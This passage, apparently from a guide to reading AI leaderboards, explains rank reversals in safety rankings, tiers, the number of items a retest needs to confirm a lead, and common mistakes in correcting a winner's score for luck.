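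But reversals can be possible without being common. Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models across four tests and found 16 clear reversals, or 6%. Most involved Llama-3.2-3B. On the science questions, its drop disappeared when the researchers presented the two examples as earlier turns in a conversation. *SafetyRepro*'s criterion is also strict, since a ranking fails if even one pair changes order under any of the settings tried. A ranking could easily fail because three models of similar quality change order among themselves, even if all three remain far safer than a fourth.

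Results at the extremes support the opposing view that coarse tiers remain useful. When Zhang reworded a judge's instructions and resampled the requests, comparisons involving the safest and the least safe model reversed in at most 1% of resamples. Zhang used only one answer per request, so new answers might produce a few more reversals.

Tiers also keep much of the information in a long ranking. Xu and colleagues sorted the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified into 15 tiers and the 208 on AlpacaEval 2 into 21. On LiveBench's 50 instruction items, 81 models formed only five tiers. These tiers account for the limited number of items, but not for a change of judge or prompt, and the boundaries between them depend on the settings.

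There is a stronger case for using tiers than for ignoring ranks entirely, because a leaderboard can reliably flag the model that complies with 60% of harmful requests. Readers should use tiers mainly to rule models out and to compare models whose tiers are far apart. Within a tier, they should give exact rank no weight and choose by cost or their own tests instead.

Li and Ni offer a practical rule for comparing two models across several settings. For each setting, they calculate an interval for the gap between the models, wide enough to cover all the comparisons on the test at once. They name a winner only if every interval lies on the same side of zero. In safety tests, the same model would have to win under each judge and prompt format. The guarantee covers only the settings that were tested.

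Leaderboard operators could help by publishing the uncertainty in their scores. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that presenting tables of average scores without standard errors implies that every difference is meaningful.

### Retesting on fresh items

Anyone can download an open model and run it again, so a reader with some computing power can replace part of the discount with a measurement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general form of the earlier formula for test length. For a one-sided test, where the reader has already named the model that should win, it becomes

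items needed = (1.645 + 0.84)² × V / lead²

The first number sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the second sets the chance of detecting a real lead at 80%. V is the variance of the difference between the two models on one item. If both have an accuracy near p and their errors have correlation q,

V = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1 − q)

At 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, V is 0.16, so confirming a lead of 4 percentage points takes 6.18 × 0.16/0.04² ≈ 620 items. Miller's two-sided version, which also allows for the other model winning, would require about 785.

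The correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), the value a correlation of 0.5 implies.

| True lead | Items needed, errors correlated at 0.5 | Items needed, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pp | 155 | 310 |
| 4 pp | 620 | 1,240 |
| 2 pp | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| 1 pp | 9,900 | 19,800 |

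Asking each question several times can reduce the number of items needed, because averaging the answers reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. On a 500-item mathematics test, Wang found that the standard error from this noise was typically more than twice that from the choice of questions. If the ratio were exactly two, averaging four answers per question would cut the number of items needed for a 4 pp lead from 620 to about 250. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

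Related questions make a score less precise than the same number of independent questions would. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. An honesty test with ten questions about each of 62 scenarios may therefore be much less informative than a test with 620 separate scenarios.

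When errors are independent, the discounted estimate of the winner's true score is 82.2%, with a standard error of 1.5 pp. A fresh test of 620 items has about the same standard error. Unlike the fresh score, the discount depends on the assumed bell curve and error correlation, but it requires no further testing. Combining the two estimates reduces the standard error to 1.1 pp.

Discounting can be accurate on average, but it can't show how lucky a particular winner was. In Xu and colleagues' split-half check, the winner's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by an average of 1.96 percentage points, and their correction had predicted 1.79.

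A retest can also reveal leaked items, but a lower score alone doesn't prove a leak. The winner's score should fall from 86% to about 82% on new items through luck alone. With 620 new items, even a fall to 78% would be within the normal range.

Testing on fresh items of the same kind gives no further information about r. If the claim concerns a different property, the reader should test that property directly. In the worked case, the discounted estimate leaves an uncertainty of 0.93 standard deviations on the other measure, barely less than the 1.0 for a variant the reader knows nothing about. A direct test with a reliability of 0.8 would reduce that uncertainty to 0.45.

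### Common mistakes

- Correcting twice for the same luck. The formula for equally good models puts the inflation of the best of 100 at 2.51 × 2.07 = 5.2 pp. Someone who subtracts this from the already shrunk lead of 4.2 pp would place the winner below average. Shrinking a score from fresh items to remove selection luck is the same mistake.
- Mixing raw and corrected numbers. The shrunk lead of 1.93 standard deviations belongs with the corrected correlation of 0.50. Multiplying it by the observed 0.30 corrects for noise twice and gives the 72nd percentile instead of the 83rd. Multiplying the raw 2.67 by 0.50 leaves the luck in and gives the 91st.
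- Shrinking towards the wrong average. If the whole leaderboard averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 pp, the formula takes only about one point off the winner's 86%. The family's own average takes off nearly four.
- Planning a retest around the published lead. A lead of 8 pp seems to need only 155 items, but if the true lead is 4 pp, a test of that length will confirm it only about a third of the time.
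- Treating a failed retest as proof that two models are equal. A short test often misses a real lead, so the reader should look at the interval around the difference and check whether it still includes gaps large enough to matter.
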